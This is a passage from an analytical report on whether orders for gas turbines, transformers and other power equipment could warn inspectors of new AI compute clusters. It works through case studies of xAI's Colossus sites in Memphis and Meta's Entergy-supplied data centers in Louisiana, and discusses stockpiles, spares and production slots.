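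| 13 October 2025 | 2 | By the end of 2026 | About 14 months | xAI, confirmed in January 2026 |
| 17 December 2025 | 3 | One in 2027, two in 2028 | 12 to 36 months | xAI, confirmed in January 2026 |
| 6 March 2026 | 7 | Monthly from May 2029 | 38 to 44 months | Unconfirmed |

Fourteen months is a short wait for a large gas turbine. In March 2026, Noble estimated that the typical wait was more than five years. Doosan was new to exporting and had contracts for only eight turbines in October 2025, so it may have had spare production capacity or turbines already being built. xAI may also have reserved the turbines earlier, which would make its true wait longer than the table shows.

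The increase to 38 months could mean that Doosan's factory filled up, since its total orders had risen from eight turbines to 23 by March. It could also reflect when the buyer wanted the turbines. Few sites could install seven large turbines at once, and a monthly schedule may suit the buyer's construction crews as much as the factory.

Cook reports that Doosan also agreed in early March to supply three turbines of the same size to the utility Korea Southern Power, for two plants due to start commercial operation in December 2029. Both are combined-cycle plants, which add a steam turbine to the gas turbines and take many months to install, so the Korean turbines will probably have to arrive by early 2029, somewhat before the first American one. This suggests that Doosan could have delivered to the United States before May 2029, unless it gives domestic utilities priority. The 38 months are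 therefore best read as an upper limit on how long the factory needed.

### How much warning the Doosan orders gave

Musk confirmed the buyer 12 weeks after Doosan's first announcement, the same delay assumed in the earlier calculations. The announcement came 63 weeks before the end of 2026, and installation adds 16 weeks, so an observer who waited for Musk had 67 weeks of warning. If xAI needed 104 weeks to build a new site for the turbines, construction would have begun 37 weeks before the observer knew the buyer. Even if construction took only 78 weeks, delivery was so quick that the order would have given warning 11 weeks later than satellite imagery.

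That delay is also a poor guide to a secret project. It depended on a research firm naming the buyer and on Musk choosing to confirm it, and nobody running a hidden cluster would confirm it. Without Musk's confirmation, an observer might have had nothing better than customs records.

The buyer of the seven turbines was already building its data center in March 2026, according to both The Asia Business Daily and Cook. If so, satellites could see the site before anyone outside the deal heard of the order. An observer could still learn from the order that one of the many American sites under construction was due to receive 2.66 gigawatts of generating equipment, which an image of the site's foundations could not show. The delivery date alone would suggest a longer warning. The first turbine is due about 165 weeks after the announcement, so with 16 weeks of installation and 104 of construction,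 an observer would have 77 weeks to identify the buyer before satellites could.

### Entergy's purchases for Meta

Meta is building a data center near Holly Ridge in Richland Parish, in north-east Louisiana. Entergy Louisiana, a regulated utility with 1.1 million customers, will supply the electricity. To do so, it needed the Louisiana Public Service Commission to approve three combined-cycle gas plants (2,262 megawatts in total), a long transmission line and upgrades to its substations.

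Entergy started buying before it applied, or very soon afterwards. The Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Referral of Interlocutory Ruling to Commissioners for Immediate Review* cites testimony from Phillip May, Entergy Louisiana's chief executive, that the company had to begin engineering and buying long-lead materials in 2024 to meet the customer's schedule. Entergy did not publish the dates of individual orders. Kunkel (2025), an energy analyst testifying for two non-profit groups, used the payment schedule for the first two plants but had to black out the amounts in the public version.

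The dates can be estimated from Entergy's schedule. It planned to have the first two plants running in December 2028 and the third a year later. Kunkel reports that an Entergy witness said a new plant typically takes five years, and up to six in the current market, and that Entergy later raised this to between six and six and a half years. To finish by December 2028, a five-year project would have had to start around the beginning of 2024, and a six-year project at the end of 2022, before the year in May's testimony. Entergy therefore either beat its own estimates or already had a place in a turbine maker's queue when it signed with Meta.

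The transformer order can be dated in a similar way. Kunkel writes that Meta's electricity contract takes effect on 1 December 2026 at the earliest, and only after Entergy has partly energised a new substation called Smalling. The average lead time for power transformers in 2024 was 120 weeks. Counting back 120 weeks, plus 16 for installation, gives an order date in late April 2024, about six months before the application. Entergy may have used a faster supplier, drawn on transformers it already had, or planned to energise the substation later, but the estimate fits May's testimony.

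### How Meta's name came out

Entergy filed the application on 30 October 2024. In the public documents it called the data center "the Project" and the buyer of the electricity "the Customer". The customer was Laidley LLC, a Meta subsidiary that opponents of the application described as recently created for the purpose. May's testimony identified Meta as Laidley's parent. In April 2025 a judge in the case could still only assume that this information was public, so Entergy probably kept that part of the testimony confidential at first.

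On Entergy's *ETR Q3 2024 Earnings Call* (2024), the day after the filing, a Bank of America analyst asked whether the customer was a data center and whether it would use a site at Holly Ridge. A senior executive declined to answer either question. The analyst had identified the correct site five weeks before the official announcement. He had probably worked it out from the public filing and a list of available industrial sites, which an inspector could also have done.

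On 4 December 2024 the state's economic development agency announced that Meta had chosen the site for a $10 billion data center optimised for AI. Meta's name became public five weeks after the application and about 32 weeks after the estimated date of the transformer order. An observer at the transformer factory could have had those 32 weeks of warning, but only by linking Entergy's substation order to Meta.

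*Direct Testimony of Devi Glick* (Glick, 2025), prepared for the environmental group Sierra Club, says that Meta planned to draw power for construction from 2025. The data center was already under construction when the commissioners approved the plants by four votes to one on 20 August 2025, The Lens reported. Entergy broke ground on the first two plants around the start of December. An inspector who treated regulatory approval as the sign of a serious project would have noticed this one later than an inspector using satellite images.

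The warning time depends on when the cluster starts. The contract allows Meta to take power from December 2026, two years before the first new plants are due, and Entergy can supply it until then from existing plants or purchased capacity. The table gives the warning for both dates.

| What happened | Date | Weeks before 1 December 2026 | Weeks before 31 December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer order (estimated) | Late April 2024 | 136 | 245 |
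| Application for approval | 30 October 2024 | 109 | 218 |
| Announcement naming Meta | 4 December 2024 | 104 | 213 |
| Approval of the plants | 20 August 2025 | 67 | 176 |

The two-year gap between the columns shows a weakness in using turbines to predict when a cluster on the grid will start running. A cluster with its own power plant has to wait for the turbines, but one with a grid connection may be able to start running chips as soon as its substation is ready. In that case, an estimate based on the turbine delivery would be far too late. The order for the substation transformers would be a better guide.

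### Why a utility's order looks ordinary

When a data center gets its electricity from the grid, the utility buys most of the heavy equipment that supplies it, and the utility's name is on the contracts with turbine and transformer makers. Utilities order such equipment every year to replace old units, connect factories and meet general growth, so a single order from a utility is no reason for suspicion.

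Entergy's plants were also hard to tell apart from its other projects. On the 2024 earnings call, its chief executive said the three Louisiana plants would share a standardised design with one announced in Mississippi a few weeks earlier, so the company could in principle move a turbine from one project to another. Entergy also put the third plant at Waterford, an existing power station near New Orleans, at the other end of the state from Meta's site, so an observer who learned where that turbine was going would have looked for a data center in the wrong place.

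Much of the grid equipment was no easier to attribute. Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) sets out a plan that includes:

- transformers at Smalling to lower the voltage from 500 to 230 kilovolts for Meta
- six substations on Meta's property
- a 60-mile, 500-kilovolt line between two existing substations, Mount Olive and Sarepta
- a transformer at Sarepta rated at 1,200 megavolt-amperes, enough to carry roughly 1,200 megawatts

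The six substations point clearly to a large customer, but the Sarepta transformer, one of the biggest items on the list, does not. Entergy classified the line and its equipment, which cost about $546 million, as improvements to the whole system and wanted all its customers to pay for them. Glick argued that Entergy had not shown that it needed the line now for anyone but Meta. Both had access to confidential documents and still disagreed about whom the equipment was for, so a customs officer looking at the transformer would have been unlikely to work it out.

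The same is true of the power plants. The settlement treats them as resources for all of Entergy's customers, which is reasonable because Meta's contract initially lasts 15 years and the plants can run for decades. Louisiana Economic Development's *Entergy Louisiana breaks ground on new state of the art* presents the first two as an investment in reliability and in north Louisiana's economy. Cook (2025) writes in *Entergy Louisiana Breaks Ground in Richland Parish for Two Gas-Fired Power Plants* that they will serve Meta and other customers in the region. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who read only the first could easily have missed the data center.

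Someone searching Entergy's balance sheet for unexplained growth would see the shared line at Sarepta but not the substations on Meta's land. Meta pays in full for the substations and lines built only for its own use. Under the settlement, Entergy subtracts those payments from the cost, so the equipment adds nothing to the value of the plant on its books.

A further purchase followed the same pattern. On 25 March 2026 Entergy applied to build seven more combined-cycle plants, totaling about 5.3 gigawatts, for a second data center in Richland Parish. Burgess (2026), who testified for the same two non-profit groups as Kunkel, reports that the customer is Evest LLC, another Meta subsidiary. Three of the seven plants would be in a different parish, Pointe Coupee. Entergy wants the first two running in March 2030, four years after applying, although it has estimated that a new plant takes six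 years or more. So it had probably secured at least some of the turbines before it applied. Alternatively, the dates may be unrealistic, and Burgess considers the schedule a significant risk.

### What the regulator could find out

An inspector could avoid most of this guesswork by asking the utility. Entergy withheld the payment schedule and Meta's expected demand from the public, but the commission's staff and the parties who signed confidentiality agreements could see both. The parties sent Entergy more than 1,400 requests for information. This unusually thorough examination of a single data center's power supply took place before most of the equipment could have arrived.

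It still left gaps that matter for AI. Glick complained that neither Entergy nor Meta had provided details of how the data center's demand would vary from hour to hour, or what would drive it. When the non-profit groups asked for studies supporting the amount of power Laidley wanted, Entergy produced none, and it referred some of their questions to Meta. A utility needs to know how much power a customer will use, but it doesn't need to know how many chips the customer will install.

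The groups then tried to bring Meta and Laidley into the case. A judge refused in April 2025, finding that the commission could decide on Entergy's plants without them. The groups had not tried to subpoena either company, so it is unclear how far the commission's powers would have reached. According to News From The States' *Entergy Louisiana gains regulatory approval*, neither company participated directly in the proceedings. An inspector for an AI agreement would need explicit authority to question the utility's customer as well as the utility.

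### The share of turbines for data centers

When a manufacturer does not state what an order is for, an observer can start from the share of all orders that are for data centers. Published figures for this share measure different things. GE Vernova reported about 100 buyers of gas equipment in 25 countries for the third quarter of 2026, and 20% of them were data-center operators, according to ServerNews. That is a share of customers, and the share of gigawatts could be much higher. If data-center operators each ordered four times as much capacity as the average other customer, they would account for half of the capacity ordered.

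This greatly affects estimates of future AI power. GE Vernova expects to have at least 130 gigawatts of turbines under contract by the end of 2026, a figure that probably includes slot reservations. A fifth of that is 26 gigawatts, and half is 65.

Siemens Energy's figures point towards the higher share. In April 2026, one of its regional sales executives said that data-center developers accounted for most of its new turbine orders (Womack, 2026, *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog*). She gave no percentage and did not say whether she was counting orders or capacity. Both companies' figures may also leave out turbines that utilities buy for data centers. Entergy's turbines would count as utility orders, even though it is building the plants for Meta.

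### One order from an unnamed buyer

When a manufacturer announces a turbine order without naming the buyer or the purpose, a starting estimate is a 20% chance that the buyer is a data-center operator. This estimate is based on GE Vernova's customers and assumes that each was equally likely to have placed the order.

A missing name may itself suggest that the buyer is a data-center operator. Doosan named Korea Southern Power in March 2026 but not its American data-center customer, so it seems plausible that data-center operators ask for secrecy more often than utilities. For illustration, we can assume that manufacturers withhold the names of 60% of data-center operators and 20% of other buyers. Both percentages are invented, since two Doosan contracts are too few to estimate them from.

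Of 100 customers, 20 are data-center operators, and 12 of those would be unnamed. Among the other 80, 16 would be unnamed. That makes 28 unnamed buyers, 12 of them data-center operators, so the probability rises from 20% to 43%. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

**P(data center, given no name) = (0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.43**

An observer estimating how much capacity is for data centers should start from the share of gigawatts. The table uses the illustrative 50% for this share and also varies the second assumption.

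| Assumed chance that another buyer is unnamed | Share of customers: starting from 20% | Share of gigawatts: starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 27% | 60% |
| 20% | 43% | 75% |
| 10% | 60% | 86% |

The results range from 27% to 86%, so one clue of this kind cannot settle the question, but it can help an inspector decide which orders to ask about first.

Treating a hidden buyer name as a clue to a data center would also have led an observer away from Meta. The turbine maker's customer was Entergy, and a manufacturer has little reason to hide the name of a utility. In the example, 72 of the 100 buyers are named, and only eight of those 72 (11%) are data-center operators. The observer would therefore have put Entergy's turbines near the bottom of the list, even though the commission's confidential file already linked them to Meta.

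## xAI's Colossus, built faster than the equipment queue

xAI's first large cluster, Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, started running in September 2024, about four months after work on the site began. At that year's average lead time of 120 weeks, a power transformer ordered on the first day of site work would have arrived in August 2026. Adding 16 weeks for installation, the warning formula would have put the start in December 2026, 27 months too late. xAI started so early by using a building and electrical equipment that already existed, and in 2025 it did much the same at a larger cluster nearby.

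### An empty factory and an old substation

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, an entry in the non-profit research group's database of large AI data centers, dates the start of work to 24 April 2024, when a satellite image shows a new road at a former Electrolux factory. According to Fortune (2024), Musk announced over the Labor Day weekend that 100,000 H100s were online and that the job had taken 122 days. That weekend's Monday, 2 September, is 131 days after Epoch AI's start date. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* dates the ground-breaking to May, which would explain the nine-day difference.

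It is less certain that all 100,000 chips were running by then. Epoch AI counts 25,000 on 11 August and 100,000 on 2 September, but its count relies partly on company statements. In January, Fortune (2025) reported that the facility was still not fully online.

The old factory saved xAI much of the two years assumed earlier for construction. The *S-1/A*, the prospectus of SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, also gives two years as the industry benchmark. The industrial park also had large gas and water mains, according to *xAI Update* (2025), a statement from the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW).

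A substation next to the factory could supply 8 megawatts immediately, according to MLGW's *Community Q&A on xAI* (2024). WREG reported that the utility planned to raise this to 50 megawatts by 1 August 2024 for only $760,000. Epoch AI estimates that the 25,000 chips running on 11 August drew 35 megawatts. If MLGW finished the upgrade on time, these chips, the first quarter of the cluster, could have run on the old substation alone.

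All 100,000 chips needed about 139 megawatts, so xAI had to find roughly 90 megawatts more. The first mobile gas generators, from VoltaGrid, arrived in June 2024, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. xAI also rented turbines from Solaris, a Houston company that had served oilfields. *xAI's Colossus 2*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), puts Solaris's contribution to the Memphis site at about 240 megawatts.

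The new 150-megawatt substation came later. By 5 May 2025 it was delivering 142 megawatts, with the other 8 still coming from the old one. That was 54 weeks after site work began, less than half the average wait for a power transformer. MLGW's update did not say where the transformers came from. They may have been spares, or xAI may have found a fast supplier. *The Factory That Changed Everything*, a newsletter article, claims that xAI built the substation in 97 days, but that figure is unverified and may cover only construction.

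xAI did not wait for the substation before expanding. Epoch AI estimates that the cluster had doubled to 200,000 chips, drawing 278 megawatts, by 17 February 2025. The grid could then supply at most 150 megawatts, and perhaps only 50, since an image from 6 March shows the new substation not quite connected. On-site generators must have supplied between 128 and 228 megawatts. xAI also installed 150 megawatts of Tesla batteries, which Energy Central's *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee!* describes as backup for outages and peaks in demand. Batteries can cover a short gap but don't generate power.

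### Colossus 2 and the power station across the state line

On 7 March 2025, xAI bought a warehouse in Memphis for its second cluster. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues treat the purchase as the start of the project, although Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the clearing of land next to the building to a week earlier. The warehouse had no large power supply, so xAI bought a former Duke Energy power station about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, where high-voltage lines were still standing, and filled it with trailer-mounted turbines.

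Mississippi regulators allowed the turbines to run there for up to 12 months without an air permit. They came largely from Solaris, which had committed about 1,140 megawatts to xAI across the two states. A joint venture in which xAI held 49.9% was to own most of that capacity.

Epoch AI's image from 8 September 2025 shows several turbines in place but not fully connected. By 19 October they looked connected, and Epoch AI counts the first 110,000 chips as running from that date, 33 weeks after land clearing. SpaceX claims it took 91 days, which would put the start in late July if the cluster came online on 19 October. Musk had shown racks in the building in July, so the company probably counted from the start of equipment installation rather than site preparation.

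Later stages were even faster. SpaceX says the next 110,000 chips took 64 days. The whole site still had no grid supply in spring 2026, according to Cleanview. By mid-June, its chips drew about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI.

### The power plant from abroad

In July 2025 news sites reported that xAI was buying a power plant overseas and shipping it to the United States. The story came from Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who said xAI could not get a new plant in the US in time (w.media, *Musk's xAI buys overseas power plant*, 2025). Musk replied "accurate" (TweakTown, *Elon Musk says xAI is buying an overseas power plant*).

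This is evidence that xAI intended to buy a plant, but not that it completed a purchase. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms xAI is buying an overseas power plant* relies on the same two people, and Bisnow's *Elon Musk's xAI Acquires Power Plant Site Near AI Data Centers* described the purchase only as planned. No plant, seller or shipment has been publicly identified. When Patel and his colleagues explained in September how Colossus 2 got its power, they described the Duke site and the Solaris turbines. The plan may have turned into xAI's later purchase from Doosan in Korea, but that was for new turbines rather than a second-hand power plant. The report is best treated as unconfirmed.

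### Which evidence came first

| Equipment or building | Origin | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Electrolux factory | Already standing | June or July 2024 |
| Old substation, Colossus 1 | Already installed | July 2024 at the latest |
| VoltaGrid generators | Mobile, probably rented | January 2025 at the latest |
| Turbines, Colossus 1 | At least partly rented | Four by January 2025, 35 by April |
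| First new substation | Newly built; source of transformers unknown | July 2024 |
| Tesla batteries, Colossus 1 | Probably newly made | By May 2025 |
| Second new substation | Newly built | January 2025 at the latest |
| Colossus 2 warehouse | Already standing | By May 2025 |
| Duke site and power lines | Second-hand, already installed | July 2025 |
| Southaven mobile turbines | Largely rented at first | By September 2025 |
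| 41 permanent Southaven turbines | Probably newly made | By February 2026 |
| Five Doosan turbines | Newly made | Autumn 2025; buyer in January 2026 |

The earliest trace of Colossus 1 is the road in the April 2024 image, but Epoch AI published its database in November 2025, when the site's location was already well known. In April 2024, a road beside an empty factory would have meant very little. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. Epoch AI also acknowledges that it may miss sites that no news report, rumour or existing database mentions, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

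The first evidence an observer could have used was a local news story, *What does xAI's arrival mean for Memphis' water supply and electric grid?* (2024), which the Daily Memphian published on 5 June 2024, six weeks after site work began. On 9 July, MLGW marked the old and future substations on a public map. By the end of July, community groups had formally objected to the power request in *Memphis Coalition Comments to TVA re Request to Serve xAI* (2024), addressed to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies MLGW.

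The equipment purchases were much less informative. Solaris entered the turbine rental business in July 2024 by agreeing to buy MER. Solaris (2024) told investors that MER served data centers, among other customers, but named none of them. Even someone who saw the VoltaGrid generators arrive in June would have been too late. With the 12-week delay assumed earlier, they would have worked out whose cluster it was only when it was already starting up.

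The permit application for the turbines came later still. System Report (2026), a minor site relaying documents obtained by the Memphis newspaper The Commercial Appeal, dates it to January 2025, four months after the cluster started. The application covered four turbines already running and 11 more. Aerial photographs published in April showed 35, with a combined capacity of 422 megawatts. An observer who trusted the application would have underestimated the site's power by more than half. An environmental group had commissioned the photography flight because it already suspected the site.

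Events followed a similar order at Colossus 2, but outsiders were watching xAI by then. In May 2025, MLGW publicly identified the warehouse and disclosed that xAI had discussed taking between 260 megawatts and 1.1 gigawatts from the grid. On 1 August, the mayor of Southaven acknowledged the purchase of the Duke site in a post quoted in Daily Memphian's *Southaven mayor on xAI, more MLGW customers eligible for cutoff* (2025). The state did not approve permanent turbines until March 2026, about five months after the first chips started.

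### The permanent equipment

Someone who still sees equipment orders as a useful warning could reply that temporary power only postpones the need for long-lead equipment. A company can't run a gigawatt cluster on trailer-mounted generators forever, so it eventually has to join the queue for turbines and transformers.

xAI's later purchases partly support this. At Colossus 1 it paid for a second new substation, which was connected by February 2026, and it removed many of the temporary turbines. At Southaven it has agreed with the state to remove all 69 mobile turbines by July 2027, according to xAI's *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates*. A permanent plant of 41 turbines, totaling 1.2 gigawatts, is to replace them.

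However, these purchases came too late to warn of the cluster. In May 2026, Cleanview found that none of the permanent turbines had been installed, though Colossus 2 was already running hundreds of thousands of chips. Musk confirmed the Doosan order 11 weeks after the first chips started. The permanent turbines are also fairly small, at 16.5 to 50 megawatts each, so their lead times are probably much shorter than those of large turbines.

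Replacement orders can also make a cluster appear to be growing when it isn't. The 1.2 gigawatts of permanent turbines would provide slightly less power than the mobile ones they replace, which Cleanview counted at 1.3 gigawatts in May. An observer who added the two figures would have forecast a 2.5-gigawatt site.

The reply works better for growth beyond that. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2's chips will draw about 1.5 gigawatts by early 2027. The permanent plant cannot supply that alone once the mobile turbines leave, so xAI will need a large grid connection or more turbines. The Doosan turbines would be enough if xAI installs them there.

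### First operation and growth

An inspector who wants to stop a cluster before it first runs needs a different warning from one who wants to limit its size. The table compares the two warnings, using the earliest relevant public report described above for each stage. For the doubling of Colossus 1, that is Fortune's report of xAI's second request for grid power.

| Stage | Evidence | Warning (weeks) |
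|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 starts, 2 September 2024 | Local news, 5 June 2024 | 13 |
| Colossus 1 doubles, 17 February 2025 | Second power request, 7 January 2025 | 6 |
| Colossus 2 starts, 19 October 2025 | MLGW's update, 5 May 2025 | 24 |
| Colossus 2 reaches 946 MW, 15 June 2026 | MLGW's update, 5 May 2025 | 58 |
| Colossus 2 reaches 946 MW, 15 June 2026 | Solaris's commitments, 16 September 2025 | 39 |

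Of these, only Solaris's commitments are evidence from equipment procurement. SemiAnalysis published them about five weeks before the first chips at Colossus 2 started, too late to give useful warning of those chips, but they did show that xAI was assembling about a gigawatt of generation. xAI reached that scale sooner than expected. Solaris had planned to have over 1.1 gigawatts running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027, and Southaven alone had about 1.3 gigawatts of turbines in May 2026.

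New turbines at Southaven are easier to attribute because the site and its owner are already known. Counting them is still hard. Civil rights and environmental groups believed there were 33 when they sued in April 2026, the state regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in images from mid-May.

The company using a cluster can also change. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, so an inspector who had correctly linked every generator to xAI would still have needed to learn of that contract to know who would be using the cluster.

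### How far others could copy xAI

Rented turbines come from the same factories as purchased ones. The rental company Solaris ordered 350 megawatts of them in 2024, when the supply of new equipment was already tight, according to Quartr's *Solaris Energy Infrastructure (SEI) 2024 Southwest IDEAS Conference summary* (2026). Solaris had joined the queue so that its customers wouldn't have to, much as Chevron did for Microsoft. Tracking rental fleets would give an inspector the same kind of general warning.

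The size of the rental fleets also limits how many builders can do this at once. By September 2025, xAI was using about 400 of Solaris's 600 megawatts and accounted for 67% of Solaris's order book. A second company trying to rent a few hundred megawatts that month would have had to look elsewhere or wait. Suitable sites are limited too, although xAI found two in the same metropolitan area within a year.

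Cost is a weaker limit. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion, after committing $925 million to other turbines earlier in the year. Gizmodo put the total at nearly $3 billion. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion, so even if all the turbines were for that site, they would add only about 8%. A builder that badly wants to start a year or two early would probably pay that.

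The legal risk was more serious. xAI applied for permits for some of its Memphis turbines only after they were running, and the lawsuit over Southaven threatened the whole cluster. When the plaintiffs asked for an emergency injunction, xAI answered that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the mobile turbines. Few established cloud companies would accept that risk, and one operating where regulators strictly enforced permits might not be able to start at all.

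A government building a secret cluster could exempt itself from permits, would have little to fear from lawsuits, and could keep the project out of the local press, which provided the 13 weeks of warning at Colossus 1. It would still have to hide dozens of loud, hot turbines and their fuel supply, unless the first phase was small enough to run on an existing substation, as the first 25,000 chips in Memphis may have been.

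## Stockpiles and spare stock in the US transformer market

xAI built quickly because it found a building and power equipment that already existed. A company could create the same advantage for itself by buying transformers years before it needs them. US utilities did this with small transformers in 2022 and 2023, and the effect on later orders shows how a stockpile can hide construction from someone who watches the factories.

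### Pole-mounted transformers

A pole-mounted transformer is the metal can on a utility pole that lowers the voltage for a few homes. It is far too small to power an AI cluster, but it is easy to stockpile because utilities use many similar units. Around 2018, utilities had little reason to stockpile them. T&D World's *Wired for Growth* reports that most customers could then order distribution transformers, even a few hundred at once, and receive them in 12 to 14 weeks.

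After the pandemic, demand for transformers grew faster than factories could increase production. Fayyaz writes that lead times for distribution transformers, which include pole-mounted and ground-mounted units, peaked above 100 weeks in 2023. Wood Mackenzie reports that many utilities stockpiled pole-mounted units through 2022 and 2023. In 2024 they needed fewer new ones, and lead times for these units began to fall.

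Wood Mackenzie's public summary doesn't give the size of the stockpile, the drop in orders or the new lead time. Its account has some support from Hubbell, a US maker of utility equipment, which counted "Utility customer destocking" (customers using up what they had instead of buying more) among its significant challenges in 2024. Hubbell's remark covers utility equipment in general, so it supports the timing but not the scale.

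In 2022 and 2023 utilities ordered more pole-mounted transformers than they were installing, so an estimate of grid construction based on orders would have been too high. In 2024 they could keep installing transformers from stock while ordering fewer, so the same method would have given an estimate that was too low.

Many smaller utilities had no stockpile. In August 2022 the American Public Power Association (APPA), which represents community-owned utilities, surveyed 95 of them. They reported a lack of stock in their yards and had deferred or canceled one in five projects (APPA, *Public Power Distribution Transformer Demand Survey Summary*, 2022). In another survey that year, 80% of respondents held fewer distribution transformers than in 2018, and the median stock was down by a quarter (APPA, 2022). A 2023 APPA brief added that 30% saw a high risk of running out within a month.

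The 95 utilities served about 71,000 meters each on average, while Entergy Louisiana alone has 1.1 million customers. Larger utilities have more cash and closer ties to manufacturers, so they probably did most of the stockpiling, which may have lengthened the wait for everyone else. *Electricity Grid* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), is consistent with this. Larger utilities generally told GAO that their lead times had grown relatively little, while one municipal utility said its quotes for distribution transformers had gone from an average of 10 months to between one and seven years.

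### Why ground-mounted and large units behaved differently

Ground-mounted distribution transformers sit in steel cabinets on concrete pads. Single-phase units mostly serve homes, and three-phase units serve larger buildings, including data centers. Wood Mackenzie's average wait for ground-mounted units rose to about 75 weeks in 2024, while waits for pole-mounted units were getting shorter. Differences in demand explain much of this divergence, as Wood Mackenzie's estimates from September 2025 show.

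| Type | Growth in US demand, 2019–2025 | Shortage in 2025 (units) | Forecast for 2030 (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole-mounted | 35% | 43,858 | 7,915 surplus |
| Ground-mounted, single-phase | 44% | 51,670 | 32,971 short |
| Ground-mounted, three-phase | 69% | 27,546 | 43,731 short |

Wood Mackenzie expects the shortage to grow for only one of the three types, the one that data centers use. The table also shows that the stockpile eased the shortage of pole-mounted units but did not end it.

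Stockpiling may not be the main reason that waits for pole-mounted units fell. Waits also fell for ground-mounted units, although Wood Mackenzie had reported no stockpile of them. By early 2025 the average lead time was 30 weeks for three-phase ground-mounted units and 20 weeks for single-phase ones, less than half the 2024 figure, but three months later the three-phase average was back up to 46 weeks. New production and imports could have shortened the waits for all three types.

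Lead times for power transformers and generator step-up transformers stayed near 150 weeks in 2024. Between 2019 and 2025, demand grew by 116% for power transformers and 274% for generator step-up transformers. Utilities had limited opportunity to stockpile either type because most large units are custom-built.

### Keeping large transformers in stock

For its 2023 report, GAO interviewed officials from ten utilities about transformers of 100 megavolt-amperes or more, roughly the size an AI cluster needs. Some officials said these cost as much as $10 million each, and some said their utility could not afford a spare. One utility paid over $400,000 to move one transformer about 275 miles by road. A stored transformer also needs protection from weather and attack, and regulators may not let a utility charge its customers for idle equipment.

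A spare transformer is hard to fit because it must match the voltages on both sides of the substation, and its impedance must suit the equipment around it. Impedance is a transformer's opposition to alternating current, expressed as a percentage. The largest current that can flow in a short circuit is roughly the rated current divided by that percentage. A 100-megavolt-ampere unit feeding 34.5-kilovolt equipment has a rated current of about 1,670 amperes. A short circuit could draw about 16,700 amperes if the unit's impedance is 10%, or about 33,500 if it is 5%. Breakers that can interrupt 25,000 amperes could handle the lower current but not the higher one. Transformers with different impedances also share a load unevenly when they run in parallel, so one may overheat.

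The US power system has more than 80,000 types of transformer, according to a 2024 National Infrastructure Advisory Council report cited by Utility Dive. Thomas, Boucher and Mendrek-Laske write in *Transformer troubles* that utilities often demand customised components, even small ones, which limits how much factories can produce. Utilities told GAO that moving to standard designs would be very expensive and could mean rebuilding parts of the grid.

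A company building new AI clusters has a much easier task, because it can design each site around the transformers it already owns. It could choose one model, buy ten and use the same breakers at every site. At $10 million each, ten would cost $100 million, about 0.3% of Epoch AI's cost estimate for Colossus 2. Prices have risen since 2023, but even at double the price, ten would cost only about 0.6% of that estimate.

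The stock would restrict where the company could build. A 345-kilovolt transformer is useful only near a 345-kilovolt line, unless the site has its own power plant and the builder sets the voltages. An inspector who knew the transformers' specifications could therefore rule out many locations.

### Spares, shared reserves and refurbished units

Most of the utilities GAO interviewed kept spare equipment, in storage or connected to the grid as backup. Some could also replace a critical transformer with one from a less important substation. Utilities share spares through voluntary schemes such as the Spare Transformer Equipment Program. The American Public Power Association (2024) also runs an online exchange where members can ask each other for urgently needed equipment.

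The US government has considered a national reserve of large transformers. In 2017 the Department of Energy recommended supporting the industry's own schemes instead. Industry representatives later told GAO that federal purchases could worsen the shortage, and that a reserve would need many types of transformers to be useful.

These reserves are meant for failures and attacks, so an ordinary developer would struggle to get a transformer from one. A utility that gave up a large spare would have no backup for the two years or more that a replacement takes. A government that controls its grid could accept that risk for a secret cluster. It could also take a transformer out of a minor substation and place no factory order until it wanted a replacement.

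Records of spare transformers would help an inspector. According to GAO, one US regional grid operator already requires utilities to describe their spare inventories and sharing agreements, and some utility officials suggested that the government compile a nationwide list of available spares. If a spare disappeared from such a list and no substation had failed, the inspector would have good reason to ask where it went.

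Developers can also avoid waiting for a new transformer by using a refurbished one. Reuters' *US power transformer buyers scramble for imports, factory slots* (2026) reports that some developers refurbish older units to use until new ones arrive. In that case there is still a new order, but it no longer indicates when the site can start. If the old unit is good enough to keep, there may be no new order. Workers will still know about the refurbishment, since GAO notes that refurbishing large units is labour-intensive and takes specialised training.

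### Production slots without a site

A buyer can also reserve production slots instead of stockpiling finished transformers. Michael Novev, a consultant at the engineering firm Burns & McDonnell, told Reuters that developers often pay large premiums or buy slots well in advance, sometimes without a specific project. pv magazine describes companies buying slots before choosing a site, but it draws on the Reuters article, so it isn't independent confirmation.

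Wood Mackenzie describes buyers who commit years ahead but give only the main characteristics, such as voltages and capacity. They confirm the details with the manufacturer 16 weeks before production starts. This probably works best for models that a factory makes repeatedly, because a custom unit needs design work earlier. When buyers order this way, even the manufacturer's sales staff may not know the site until the last year or so. They would know the buyer and the approximate capacity much sooner, as GE Vernova's staff would have with Chevron's turbines.

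It is harder to tell how much of this early buying is for AI. In November 2025, the South Korean manufacturer LS Electric announced a $312 million contract to supply 525-kilovolt transformers for a large new data center in the south-eastern United States. Reuters reports that the buyer was a utility and that deliveries would run from 2027 to 2029, but names neither the utility nor the data center's user. Observers therefore knew the purpose, region and voltage at least 13 months before the first delivery. The transformers were bought for one site rather than for stock, although the utility could presumably send some of the later units to another substation of the same voltage.

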